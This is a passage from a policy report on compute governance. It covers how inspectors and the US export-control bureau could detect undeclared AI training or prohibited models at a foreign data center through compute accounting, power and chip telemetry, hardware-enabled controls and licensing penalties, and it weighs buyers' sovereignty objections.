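An inspector who re-runs logged answers learns nothing about answers the operator left out of the log. To look for those, the inspector can use compute accounting, which means adding up the work the operator has declared, comparing it with the work the chips could have done, and investigating the difference. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a way to check that a known data center has done no large amount of undeclared work. The paper is about treaties between governments, but the arithmetic is the same for a single site.

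### Adding up the site's work

The inspector first estimates how many tokens the example site could produce. Each H100 can perform 989 trillion operations per second, and the declared model needs about 200 billion operations per token. Utilization is the share of their top speed that the chips reach in practice. At 30 percent utilization, the site could produce

10,000 × 989 trillion × 0.30 ÷ 200 billion ≈ 14.8 million tokens per second

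That comes to 1.28 trillion tokens a day. If the owner declares 0.9 trillion, 30 percent of the site's capacity is unexplained. That is the capacity of 3,000 chips running all day.

But the 30 percent utilization was a guess, and the answer depends heavily on it:

| Utilization | Possible tokens per day | Unexplained share if the owner declares 0.9 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 0.85 trillion | None |
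| 25 percent | 1.07 trillion | 16 percent |
| 30 percent | 1.28 trillion | 30 percent |
| 35 percent | 1.50 trillion | 40 percent |

The earlier estimates for this site assumed 20 percent, but at that figure the chips could not have produced even the declared total. If the true figure is between 25 and 35 percent, the unexplained share is between 16 and 40 percent. A hidden cluster of 760 chips, about the size that triggers the remote access rule, would be only 7.6 percent of the site, which is much smaller than the uncertainty in the unexplained share.

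Real utilization varies far more than this. Baker and colleagues put it anywhere from below 1 percent to around 90 percent, depending on the work, the hardware and the software. They recommend that inspectors assume a high figure, because otherwise an operator could hide work by running more efficiently than expected. But an honest operator with an inefficient site then fails the check. If the example site runs at 25 percent and the inspector assumes 35 percent, the owner has to explain 40 percent of the site's capacity when the true gap is 16 percent.

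### Narrowing the range

The inspector can replace the guess with a measurement by running the declared model on a few of the site's own servers and counting the tokens. The test has to use a realistic mix of requests. It should also count the text that customers send in, because the chips process that too, and do so faster than they generate answers. If measured utilization is between 29 and 31 percent, the unexplained share is between 27 and 32 percent.

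Much of that remainder may be idle time, since a site that answers questions has quiet hours. The owner can keep a log of when each server was waiting for requests, restarting or broken, and the inspector can compare it with the server's electricity use. If the log and the meter readings both show that the chips were idle for 25 percent of their chip-hours, only 2 to 7 percent of the site's capacity is left unexplained. A hidden cluster of 760 chips running all day would be slightly too large to fit within that share, but the PLA supplier's sixteen chips, 0.16 percent of the site, would fit easily.

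Power records for each server are more useful than a total for the site. Suppose again that the owner runs DeepSeek on twelve servers and logs none of the answers. Twelve servers are too few to show up in the total, but each would draw power around the clock with no answers logged, which is easy to notice in its own records.

The owner could respond by spreading the same work across all 1,250 servers, using each one for about 14 minutes a day. To catch that, the inspector needs records for every minute and should look for periods when a server was busy but logged nothing. Switching models takes time, so the inspector should expect a pause before and after each of these periods.

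An owner could also pad the log with invented answers so that the declared work seems to use all the capacity. Re-running a random sample would catch text that the declared model didn't generate, and a search for identical entries would catch simple copying.

Accounting is harder for a site that trains models. Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. An operator might declare a training run of 10^25 operations when the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. The extra 0.5 × 10^25 could be legitimate repetition or a second, hidden job. Inference doesn't normally involve this kind of repetition, so the example site avoids the problem.

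### Signals that don't require reading customer data

A provider or inspector can collect several kinds of evidence about what chips are doing without seeing any requests, answers or weights.

| Signal | What it can help distinguish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counters, such as activity, clock speed and temperature | Busy chips from idle ones; training from other work | Whoever controls the server's software can falsify them |
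| Memory use | A large model from a small one | Software often reserves most of the memory in advance |
| Traffic between chips | Training across many servers from separate copies of a finished model | Visible only inside the site |
| Power | Busy chips from idle ones; training from inference | The same power can mean very different amounts of computing |
| Traffic in and out of the site | Transfers of very large files, such as weights or training data | Text takes up very little space |

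Network volume is fairly weak evidence of undeclared work. If the hidden cluster of 760 chips produced text at the same rate as the rest of the site, its answers would add about 36 megabits per second to the site's traffic, which many home broadband connections can carry.

According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), the electricity company can see the load of a 10,000-chip site, but the size of the load doesn't show that the site is doing AI work.

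Providers already have some of this evidence. In the April study, Ansari rated billing records, which include chip-hours and network use, as ready for regulators to use now. H100s also have built-in counters for operations, memory access and traffic between chips, but Nvidia designed the counters for debugging, and they aren't protected against tampering. An inspector who can't trust the counters can instead run small test tasks on the chip and time them. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) found that changes in the timing can reveal whether other work is using the chip.

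### Telling training from other work

The example site has declared only inference, so any training there would be undeclared work. The remote access rule also restricts training more than any other activity.

In each training step, the model processes some data, then the software works out how each weight should change and updates the weights. Inference involves only the first of these stages. How fast the weights update depends mainly on the speed of the chip's memory, so the processor does less during the update and its power use dips briefly.

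In the widest test of this idea, Rahman and Tajdari (2026, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*) read nine ordinary chip counters once a second during 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip. The runs included training, inference, scientific computing, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. Their classifier, a program that sorts the readings into categories, distinguished training from everything else with 98.2 percent accuracy.

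They then disguised the training in 20 ways, for example by mixing it with inference or slowing the chips down. The classifier detected an average of 92 percent of disguised runs when it had not seen that type of disguise before. On the hardest types, its accuracy was between 43 and 87 percent.

It also misidentified about 3 percent of other work as training. If that rate applied to every chip at the example site, about 300 chips would be wrongly flagged at any moment. An inspector could reduce the number by looking for groups of connected chips that are flagged together, because training a large model needs many chips at once.

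The results are reliable only if the readings are accurate. A cloud provider that controls the server's operating system can use this method to check its tenants. But a tenant on a bare server could send false readings to the provider, and a site owner could send them to an inspector.

An inspector can avoid that problem with a separate sensor. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and recorded the current for five seconds at a time. They tested 17 open-weight language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97 percent accuracy, including on models it had not seen before.

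The classifier detected three of the four disguises tested at least 99 percent of the time. The fourth mixed inference with small updates to an adapter, and its detection rate was between 48 and 88 percent, depending on the model. Adding a rule to detect the dip in power raised that rate to at least 98 percent. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 percent.

Putting a probe on every chip at the example site would take 10,000 probes, so a single meter on the site's power supply would be far cheaper. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated such a meter in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. Large training runs alternate between computing and communication about once a second, which makes the site's power use rise and fall at the same rate. Their method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised runs, with a false alarm rate of 1 percent. The best disguise hid training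 in up to 73 percent of five-minute observations, but over a full day the method still caught at least 87 percent of runs disguised this way.

These figures come from simulated power data in which the main training run accounted for 90 percent of the AI load. A hidden run on 7.6 percent of the example site's chips would be much harder to detect. Other work whose power use has a similar rhythm would also set off the alarm.

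### Comparing a chip with recordings of its declared work

The classifiers above look for signs of training. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart suggested instead recording what the declared work looks like on the operator's own chips, then investigating anything that looks different. With this approach, the inspector doesn't have to predict what an operator might hide or how.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports a November test on one H200 GPU that used the chip's supply current to look for undeclared work. The method detected all 188 periods of training hidden between periods of inference, usually within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of work that matched its declaration.

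That is a good result for one chip. At the same rate, 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day, so an inspector would have to ignore most isolated alarms. The test model was also tiny, with 168 million parameters.

An operator can defeat the method by secretly training a model while the inspector makes the recordings used to set the alarm threshold. Kimpson added 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 samples that set the threshold. The method then completely missed one kind of hidden training, and it raised no extra alarms that would have revealed the problem. The inspector therefore has to confirm what the chip is running during the recording, for example with a hardware report.

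The most useful test for the example site would check whether the method detects an operator replacing one finished model with another, but Kimpson tested only for hidden training.

### No signal shows where a model comes from

None of these signals shows which country a model comes from. American and Chinese models of the same size and design do the same kinds of calculation, and the chips use about the same power. Rahman and Tajdari's inference runs included DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as well as models from Microsoft and Mistral, and their classifier put them all in one category.

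A comparison with recordings might detect a switch to a model of a different size, but an operator could avoid detection by choosing a similar model. The clearest example is DeepSeek's Llama-based version of R1. For each token, the chips perform the same operations as they would for the original Llama, but on different numbers.

The signals can still tell an inspector on which servers to use the tests that do identify a model.

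### What a power meter can miss

It's tempting to use an electricity meter to measure computing directly, since every operation uses energy. The meter shows only the total:

energy = (energy per declared operation × declared operations) + (energy per hidden operation × hidden operations) + overhead

The operator can change how much energy each operation uses. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured this on Nvidia A100 chips in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* The operations that used the most energy used about 25 times as much as those that used the least. Most of the difference came from the number format, which is how many bits the chip uses for each number. The values also mattered, because multiplying zeros uses less energy. An operator could do the declared work with low-energy operations, claim that it needed high-energy ones, and use the difference for hidden work.

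The researchers calculated the most hidden work that a meter reading could conceal, as a share of what the chip could do at full speed in the declared format:

| What the inspector knows or assumes, in addition to the meter reading | Most hidden work the reading could conceal |
|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| Also the energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it at a known clock speed | 0.34 |
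| Also that the hidden work resembles a real language model | 0.071 |
| Also that the chip was never cold and unused | 0.059 |

The first figure is above 1 because hidden work could use a faster number format. This worst case assumes the operator can make every favorable choice at once. When the researchers tried to hide work on a real chip, the highest figure they reached was 0.41.

The lower figures require information that inspectors can't yet get. Re-running the declared work helps only if the inspector knows the chip's clock speed, and no method for checking that is ready to use. Without the clock speed, the limit stays at about 1. Even 0.059 would be a lot of computing at the example site, equal to 590 chips at full speed, if the result for single chips held for the whole site, which the researchers did not establish.

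Power draw is much better evidence of idleness. The idle A100 used between 63 and 96 watts, while a busy one can use several hundred. So a meter on each server can support the owner's idle-time log, but it can't show how much work a busy server did.

### Proving that something did not happen

By Baker and colleagues' reasoning, to confirm a negative claim, such as that no prohibited model runs at a site, an inspector must verify the declared work and rule out undeclared work on the known chips. To confirm such a claim for a whole company or country, the inspector would also have to rule out hidden data centers.

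An operator can support its claim that it did no forbidden work by showing that its chips were busy with something else or couldn't have done that work. Scher and Thiergart consider limiting the connections between chips a promising way to show that they couldn't. A site could divide its chips into groups of 128 with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. Each group could still run finished models, but training one large model across many groups would be very slow. Inspectors could check the network equipment without seeing any code.

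At the example site, a group would be sixteen servers. The limit would be good evidence against large-scale training, though better methods for training over slow connections could weaken that evidence. The limit would not stop anyone from running a Chinese model that has already been trained, since one server is enough to run it.

The most ambitious proposal, in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), is to put each chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. This "guarantee processor" could sign a statement that the chip had followed a set of rules up to a certain date, without revealing anything else. If the rule were to load only approved weights, signed statements from all 10,000 chips would be close to proof that the site had never run a prohibited model.

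Nobody can buy such a system yet. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that it would take two to five years to develop. Petrie and colleagues expect early versions to compromise on security and to need occasional physical inspections. They also acknowledge that malicious intent "is not a technical property observable on-chip". For example, the processor could confirm that an approved model translated a document, but it couldn't tell whether the document was for the PLA.

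Simpler methods are closer to being ready for use but are easier to evade. Scher and Thiergart thought operators could begin keeping registers of their chips' work within a year. Ansari judged that tamper-resistant meters inside chips still needed research, and cited an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to come into widespread use. Baker and colleagues expected that operators could get around methods based on chips and sensors until those methods had much more research and testing.

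They consider whistleblower programs and staff interviews the most readily available methods. At the example site, a technician might know that twelve servers had different software from the rest. Giving employees a safe way to report this would cost little, but it is hard to predict whether anyone would use it.

All of these proposals are for detecting large-scale work. Baker and colleagues limit their study to thousands of chips running for months, so a front company with sixteen chips is far below the scale they consider.

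Data centers that do several kinds of work are harder to account for. A university might use the same chips for weather models and language models, and there may be no standard way to verify the weather calculations. Baker and colleagues suggest moving such work to ordinary processors or developing separate checks for it. The example site doesn't have this problem, because it has declared only one kind of work.

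### Privacy and trade secrets

Monitoring can reveal more than the inspector needs to know. Gargiulo and Kulp cite studies in which researchers used physical signals to recover the design and weights of AI models, so a probe that can distinguish training from inference might also help someone steal a model.

The inspector can reduce this risk by collecting less detail. Gargiulo and Kulp found that their classifier worked almost as well at 1/256 of the original sampling rate. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping the recordings at the site, where inspectors would examine them under the owner's supervision. An automated test could then report only whether the site had passed.

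Companies also have reason to object because compute accounting can reveal commercial secrets. Utilization shows how efficiently an operator runs its servers, and idle time shows how much demand it has. A competitor could use both to set its prices. A pass-or-fail report protects this information as long as the site passes. If the site fails, the inspector needs details to find out why, and honest sites will sometimes fail because utilization is hard to estimate. The contract should therefore set out who can see the details and what they may do with them.

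Customers' requests are even more sensitive. A Malaysian hospital's requests, for example, could contain patient records. Compute accounting needs only the number of tokens, but checking that the tokens are real requires storing some requests and answers. Ansari found in the September study that monitoring individual requests raises more serious privacy problems than monitoring training runs.

Baker and colleagues propose keeping the data for only a few days, encrypting it, storing it in the customer's country, or letting large customers hold their own logs. They estimate that storage would add about 0.01 percent or less to the cost of running the model. So the main obstacle is trust. The hospital may accept these terms from a Malaysian auditor but not from an American agency.

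Monitoring data centers in many countries also raises a political objection, because the government doing it would learn a great deal about those countries' industries. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without restraint could centralize information and power. Malaysia could reasonably ask that its own officials take part in inspections and that Washington receive only the results.

Scher and Thiergart note that more access can make up for immature technology. An inspector who can read the code on a server doesn't need to infer what the server is doing from its power use. An owner that keeps inspectors out has to rely on sensors and records, which today can't rule out a small amount of hidden work.

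## Blocking prohibited models and acting on a breach

Once a prohibited model is detected, someone still has to stop it from running by keeping the weights from loading, cutting off the customer, or penalizing the operator heavily enough that it ends the breach. Who can do this depends mainly on who controls the server's software.

| Method | Where it works | What it would wrongly block | What it would miss |
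|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving a model out of the catalog | Managed model services | Harmless uses, such as security research on the model | Renamed derivatives; weights that customers upload |
| A ban in the rental contract | Any rented server | Nothing directly, though nervous customers may avoid permitted models too | Any customer willing to lie |
| Scanning for known weight files | Servers whose storage the provider can read | Copies that someone stores but never runs | Altered or encrypted files |
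| Approved-only loading | Servers whose software the provider controls | New versions and fine-tuned models that nobody has reviewed yet | Military work done with an approved model |
| Chips that run only signed work | Any server with such chips, including an owner's own | Everything the signer hasn't approved, including ordinary scientific work | Military work done with an approved model |

### Managed services and rented servers

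A managed model service is the easiest place to block a model. The provider removes it from the catalog, and requests for it fail for every customer within minutes. Some services let customers upload their own weights, and those uploads need the same checks as files on a rented server. The provider also needs a way to grant exceptions, for example to a laboratory that runs DeepSeek to test it for security flaws.

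A provider of bare servers can't block prohibited models itself, because the customer installs the software. It can ban them in the contract, but the ban is useful only if the contract also lets the provider suspend the customer quickly, keep a copy of the storage and give its findings to BIS. Without those rights, a provider that acts on a suspicion risks a lawsuit from the customer.

The provider can also scan stored files and compare their hashes with the published hashes of prohibited models. An exact match is almost never a coincidence, but changing one weight defeats the scan. A looser scan could read the description at the start of a weight file, which lists the model's layers and their sizes. This would recognize many fine-tuned copies of DeepSeek's V3. It would also flag an unrelated model trained from scratch with the same published design, and it would fail to distinguish DeepSeek's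 Llama-based R1 from an ordinary Llama. After a match of this kind, the provider should compare the weights before blocking the customer.

A provider can also allow only approved models, rather than blocking prohibited ones. In the CORDE system, for example, the software refuses to load any file whose hash isn't on an approved list. This works only if customers can't install other software. A customer with full control of a server could write a program that loads the weights without the approved loader, so the provider would have to stop renting bare-metal servers.

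At the example site, which serves one model, that imposes almost no burden. At the large cloud service in the earlier example, customers produce 3,600 fine-tuned models a year. If each review took two working days, the total would be 7,200 working days a year, or full-time work for about 30 people. A bank waiting for approval of a new version might have to keep running one with a known flaw. Most of this delay would disappear if a fine-tuned model could run as soon as a protected machine confirmed that it started from an approved one.

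How quickly a provider should cut off a customer depends on the breach. If it confirms that a customer is doing work for China's military, it should stop that work immediately. If a hospital is using an unapproved model for patient records, a sudden shutdown could hurt people, so the provider should allow two days to switch to an approved one. In both cases, the provider should first copy the server's storage, logs and memory, because memory is lost when the power goes off.

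### Chips that refuse unapproved work

No cloud provider can stop an owner that runs a prohibited model on its own servers. This is one reason IFP wants Commerce to favor cloud services over direct chip sales. An American company that operates a data center can revoke a customer's access, but a company that sells a chip loses control of it on delivery. To keep technical control after a sale, the government would need chips that block unapproved work.

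Game consoles already do something similar, since they normally run only games that the manufacturer has signed. For AI models, it could work like this:

1. The chip maker builds a public key into the chip.
2. The regulator reviews a model and signs the hashes of its weights and software with the matching private key.
3. When someone tries to load a model, a security processor hashes the files and checks the signature.
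4. If the signature is missing or wrong, the chip doesn't run the model.

The third step is the hardest because an AI chip receives a stream of small programs and blocks of numbers, and nothing identifies a particular block as part of DeepSeek. The security processor would have to monitor everything that enters the chip. Petrie and colleagues proposed a guarantee processor that would do this, but nobody sells one yet. The example site's H100s don't have one, so the method would first apply to a later generation of chips.

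A simpler design would give each chip a license that expires, whichever model it runs. The chip would stop or slow down unless the owner renewed the license, and BIS could refuse renewal after a breach. A refusal would also stop or slow all the permitted work at the site, because it would block the owner rather than a specific model.

Shorter licenses would stop a site sooner after a breach but require more renewals. If licenses last 30 days and the owner renewed them all the day before BIS confirmed a breach, the site could run for another 29 days, long enough to finish the 17-day training run in the earlier calculation. Weekly licenses would prevent this, but 10,000 chips would then need 520,000 renewals a year. If one renewal in a thousand failed by mistake, 520 chips would stop over the year, and a single stopped chip can interrupt a model spread over several chips.

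IFP notes that Nvidia has already added location verification to its Blackwell chips, which could help BIS notice that servers had left Malaysia. But location verification doesn't show which model a chip is running or stop a breach.

The main objection is that a mechanism that can refuse work can also shut down a data center. Nvidia opposed kill switches in chips in August 2025, arguing that hackers could exploit them. Anyone who stole the private key could approve any model, and a software error could stop many compliant sites on the same day.

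Buyers worry just as much about the legitimate holder of the key. Washington could share control with Malaysia, but the design would have to favor one of them. Requiring both governments to sign each license would let either one shut down the site, while requiring only one signature would let Malaysia keep the site running after a breach. A neutral organization could hold the deciding key if both governments could find one they trusted.

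### Inspectors in another country

Until such chips exist, only the law can stop an owner, and someone has to check whether the owner complies. The Bureau of Industry and Security relies mainly on end-use checks abroad, in which an officer visits a buyer to see whether goods arrived and are being used as declared. The bureau completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, all but 54 of them after shipment, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Export control officers, who work from American embassies and consulates, carried out about 88 percent of the checks.

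An American officer has no power to search a building in Malaysia. BIS can require the owner to agree to inspections as a condition of its chip license, and can treat a later refusal as a breach. The officer will normally also need the Malaysian government's cooperation. If the government refuses, BIS can't confirm how the chips are being used, even if the owner has done nothing wrong. BIS keeps an Unverified List for buyers in this position, and exporters have to take extra steps before shipping to them.

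The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reports that recent trade agreements require several countries to align with American export controls and coordinate on enforcement. These commitments are too general to establish whether an inspector may enter a server room or read a log, so the license should list the rooms inspectors may enter, the records they may read and the tests they may run. BIS already sets some conditions on how buyers run their sites. The January rule on chip exports to China, as published in the Federal Register, requires the buyer to use "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" to keep unauthorized users from reaching the chips remotely.

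The number of officers is a tighter limit. BIS had only 11 export control officers abroad in 2025, and none assigned to dozens of countries, according to a proposal by a member of Congress that would require at least 30 (Kamlager-Dove (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-33*). In July 2026, the head of BIS told Congress that it had 25 enforcement officials overseas (Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*). The two counts may cover different jobs, or BIS may have sent more people abroad in between.

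If 11 officers carried out 88 percent of the 2025 checks, each did about 147, which leaves around a day and a half per check, including travel and paperwork. With 25 officers, each check could take nearly four days. In that time, an officer could compare serial numbers on a sample of servers, but not re-run 3,000 answers or go through a year of power records. BIS would need specialists or outside auditors for the last two tasks.

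The administration has asked Congress to fund a much larger agency in fiscal year 2027. The table combines figures from Kessler and the law firm article *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (Torres, 2026).

| | Fiscal year 2026 | Request for fiscal year 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| BIS's total budget | $235 million | $450 million |
| Enforcement budget | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | 299 | 669 |
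| Enforcement officials overseas | 25 | 65 |

Kessler told the committee that enforcement resources were "spread too thin" and that officials had more cases and leads than they could handle. The request would bring BIS to 1,077 positions, with 290 more enforcement agents in the United States, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*. It would also add 38 engineers to support licensing decisions and testify in criminal cases. They may be the most useful addition for checking models, because most of the evidence is technical.

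Congress may approve most of the money. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released spending bills on November 12, and its *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* lists $414.2 million for BIS. That is 76 percent more than in 2026, but it is still a committee proposal.

Money alone may not be enough. GAO, Congress's audit agency, found that BIS grew from 403 funded positions in fiscal year 2013 to 585 in fiscal year 2024 without a long-term workforce plan. BIS last did bureau-wide workforce planning in 2016. The new request is also almost entirely for enforcement rather than licensing support, according to Sheppard Mullin's *More Guards, No Guides*. Licensing officers would have to write the conditions about models, and BIS already processed about 30,500 license applications in 2025, before the November rule added more.

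### Evidence of a breach

Suppose power records from the example site show twelve servers running under heavy load for a month without logging any answers. The owner might attribute this unexplained work to its engineers testing the hardware. An inspector then visits, copies the servers' storage and finds files whose hashes match a DeepSeek model. The match practically rules out a mistaken identification, but an employee could have downloaded the files without running them. That would be very hard to believe if software logs showed that the servers loaded the files just before the power use rose.

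BIS can generally fine a company for breaking a license condition without proving intent, while criminal prosecutors have to prove that the defendant acted willfully. For the twelve servers, the files and logs could support a fine, but a prosecutor would also want messages showing who ordered the work.

The parties to a loan or rental contract can set an easier test by making unexplained use a breach, so that the lender never has to prove which model ran. But if the example site had to account for only 98 percent of its chip-hours each month, it could leave the twelve servers unexplained and still comply, since they are just under 1 percent of the site. A 99.5 percent requirement would catch them, but ordinary crashes and incomplete logs could put an honest owner in breach. A better term would require an explanation for any single server that runs for more than, say, 24 hours without logging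 its work.

Mistakes can do lasting damage. Kamlager-Dove's amendment includes a finding that failed or inconclusive checks can lead BIS to put companies on watch lists by mistake or deny them export privileges. Before facing a serious penalty, the owner should get a chance to reply and a test by a second laboratory, just like a seller accused of renaming a Chinese model. BIS should also judge the owner's conduct separately from the tenant's. An owner that finds a tenant's breach, stops it and reports it has done what the license is meant to make owners do, and a heavy fine would discourage other owners from looking for breaches.

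### What the government can do once the chips are installed

BIS has the most leverage before it approves a shipment. The chips at the example site will keep working even if BIS later withdraws its approval, so several penalties affect only the owner's future purchases.

| Measure | Effect on a site that already has its chips | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | Immediate cost | Hard to collect from a company with no American assets |
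| Criminal charges | Possible prison sentences and forfeiture | Slow; requires proof of intent and access to the defendants |
| License revocation | Stops further shipments and licensed transfers | Doesn't switch off installed chips |
| Denial order or Entity List | Cuts off new chips, American parts and much technical support | Existing servers can run until they break |
| Loss of designation | Ends official promotion of the package | The site's owner may not belong to the consortium |
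| Loan default | The lender can demand early repayment | Ends when the borrower repays |
| Withdrawal of the American model | Stops the approved service | Gives the owner a reason to load another model |
| Measures against the host country | New import restrictions or stricter chip licensing | Also hurts operators that followed the rules |

The maximum civil fine per violation is twice the value of the transaction or about $374,000, whichever is greater. Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement* quotes an American official who considers this too little to deter violations, and contrasts it with the maximum of $1.2 million per violation under the law on military exports. If the transaction's value is one year's rent, the owner could be fined up to $560,000 over a customer paying $280,000 a year for two servers, and up to $35 million over the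 Singapore reseller, which pays $17.5 million a year. If the owner made a 30 percent profit on the reseller's contract, about $5.25 million, it would still profit on average unless its chance of paying the full fine exceeded 15 percent.

BIS's civil and criminal penalties rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, and in February 2026 it fined the equipment maker Applied Materials $252 million, the most the law allowed. But a few cases account for most of the money. In fiscal year 2025, BIS completed 53 civil cases worth $108 million, of which the design software company Cadence accounted for $95 million. The other 52 cases averaged about $250,000, less than a year's rent on two of the example site's servers. BIS also sent 455 warning letters that year, more than eight for every civil case.

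The largest cases are also poor precedents for a dispute about models, because they concern goods or software that went to the wrong recipient rather than an approved buyer that ran the wrong model. Applied Materials and Cadence sold to companies on the Entity List. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia. They face up to 20 years in prison if convicted.

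CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties*, from September, notes that pending bills could raise fines further, but that government training and outreach have slowed. The slowdown matters for a new kind of rule because a Malaysian owner who doesn't understand which derivative models count as prohibited may break the condition by accident.

For the example site, a denial order is probably the most serious realistic threat. It bars a company from dealing in goods under American export controls, so the owner would struggle to replace failed chips or buy the next generation. The threat deters a company that plans to grow much more than a front company that will close after a year. BIS has also been reluctant to idle chips already running, even ones that arrived without the proper license.

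A loan gives the government more direct leverage over an owner, but few owners will have one. IFP says EXIM and DFC together have about $305 billion to commit over six years across everything they support, including energy and transport. It expected the largest American cloud companies to invest $650 billion in AI in 2026 alone.

The threat of import restrictions or stricter chip licensing against countries that tolerate evasion is broader than any of these measures. A government that wants to avoid such penalties needs to know what counts as tolerating evasion. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that the November rule includes no country-by-country evidence for choosing Malaysia and the other four. Publishing a standard, such as a minimum number of inspections or a deadline for answering BIS's requests,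 would make the threat fairer and more likely to change what governments do.

### Two proposals for checking sites

IFP wants Commerce to set basic security terms for any package that gives a foreign country direct access to a large amount of advanced computing power. Operators would have to verify their customers, document chip use and report on their compliance, as they already must to become validated end users. IFP also recommends a right to audit, which would let BIS compare those records with what it finds at the site.

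Exports to riskier countries would have stricter terms. IFP names Malaysia and Indonesia as known transshipment points, and suggests chip location checks and stronger cybersecurity there. Small exports would face few restrictions. Companies that accepted the terms could get faster licenses, which would give them a commercial reason to cooperate.

These measures are mostly practical now, and responsible companies already do much of what they require. However, IFP designed them to prevent smuggling and protect American technology, not to identify models. A usage record listing only "inference" would satisfy a customer check without showing whether the customer ran Llama or DeepSeek. BIS would have to add the model's hash to the record, along with a way to verify that the hash is correct.

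*Verifying the Stack*, a July 2026 paper by the consulting firm Alvarez & Marsal, proposes that an independent company have a permanent role in overseeing riskier sites. It also proposes that operators build the checks into a data center from the start, so that the center produces evidence of compliance as it runs. An outside specialist could spend weeks at a site that a BIS officer visits for a day or two. Five people working full time at the example site for $300,000 each would cost $1.5 million a year, less than 1 percent of the site's revenue at $2 per chip-hour.

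Alvarez & Marsal sells this service. It is the Commerce-approved security consultant for part of the Shaheen III supercomputer at KAUST, a Saudi university, and members of its team helped design the controlled environment used by G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates. These two projects are also the paper's main examples of success. The firm discloses this conflict of interest prominently. It leaves open how to accredit the consultants, control their conflicts of interest, keep a few firms from dominating the market and decide who is liable for mistakes.

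The answers to those open questions will largely determine whether the audits are any good. Letting the regulator choose the auditor would stop owners from replacing a strict one, but an auditor that depends on Commerce would have a reason to recommend more auditing.

The examples show that a site can work under strict conditions. Shaheen III operates under the terms of its BIS export license and was the world's 22nd-fastest supercomputer in June 2026. But its speed doesn't show that the auditors would catch a hidden model. Alvarez & Marsal also acknowledge that both projects had unusual support from heads of state, years of planning and individually negotiated license terms. A Malaysian company with 10,000 chips would have few of these advantages.

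The paper argues for more oversight partly because of the scale of chip smuggling. It cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s had reached mainland China illegally by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, is 66 times the size of the example site. Smuggling on this scale is a strong reason to count chips and visit data centers, but a much weaker one to monitor models at sites where all the chips are present.

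The two proposals would work best together. Operators would keep the records that IFP describes, an auditor chosen by the regulator would test them, and BIS would use its few visits for sites where the auditor found a problem or the owner refused access.

### The buyer's objection

Many governments buy AI infrastructure because they don't want another country to control a technology they depend on. In their view, a data center that American officials can inspect, and that can run only models the US government has approved, fails at its main purpose even if it is in their own country.

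In August 2025 Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, told Asia-Pacific governments that the United States wanted them to have "AI sovereignty, data privacy, and technical customization". A strict list of approved hashes conflicts with the promise of customization. If a Malaysian ministry fine-tunes an approved model on documents in Malay, the resulting file has a new hash, and the site can't run it until somebody approves it.

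Buyers also have reason to fear that Washington will use its power over the site in an unrelated dispute. The law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes growing use of export controls for foreign policy more broadly, not mainly for national security. An owner could follow every term about models and still lose access to chips over a trade dispute.

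The usual American reply is that nobody has to accept these terms and the alternatives are limited. IFP cites estimates that China made between 200,000 and 805,000 AI chips in 2025, while American companies probably sold closer to 11 million, at least 13 times as many. Buyers who need a lot of computing power soon will often have to take the American offer.

IFP doesn't think Washington should rely on this advantage alone. Besides confidential computing, it recommends data centers inside the buyer's country, so that local law applies. It also warns that countries may buy American products but keep them out of critical operations if they fear Washington will later use those products against them.

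These measures address worries about privacy much better than worries about control, because an operator that can't read a ministry's data can still switch off the servers. IFP prefers to have American companies run the data centers, which makes it easier to cut off a customer. IFP lists this as one of the security advantages.

Buyers also have more choice in models than in chips. Alvarez & Marsal report that in April 2026 Huawei's cloud business extended its model service to nine more countries. The nine include Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, four of the five countries where BIS tightened chip licensing in November. Customers there can rent access to a model from Huawei without buying chips.

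The objection is strongest against a general ban on Chinese models, because the buyer gives up useful software mainly to help American companies sell theirs. It is weaker against a ban on work for China's military, because Malaysia loses little by accepting such a ban and has its own interest in knowing who uses its data centers.

A contract could reduce the remaining risk by limiting Washington's discretion. It could list the only grounds for cutting off a site, require notice except in an emergency, let an arbitrator from a third country decide disputes, and keep hospitals and other essential services running while a dispute is pending. The United States would respond to a breach somewhat more slowly, but a buyer would have less reason to fear that Washington could shut down its ministry's AI over a dispute about steel tariffs.

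### The program's goals

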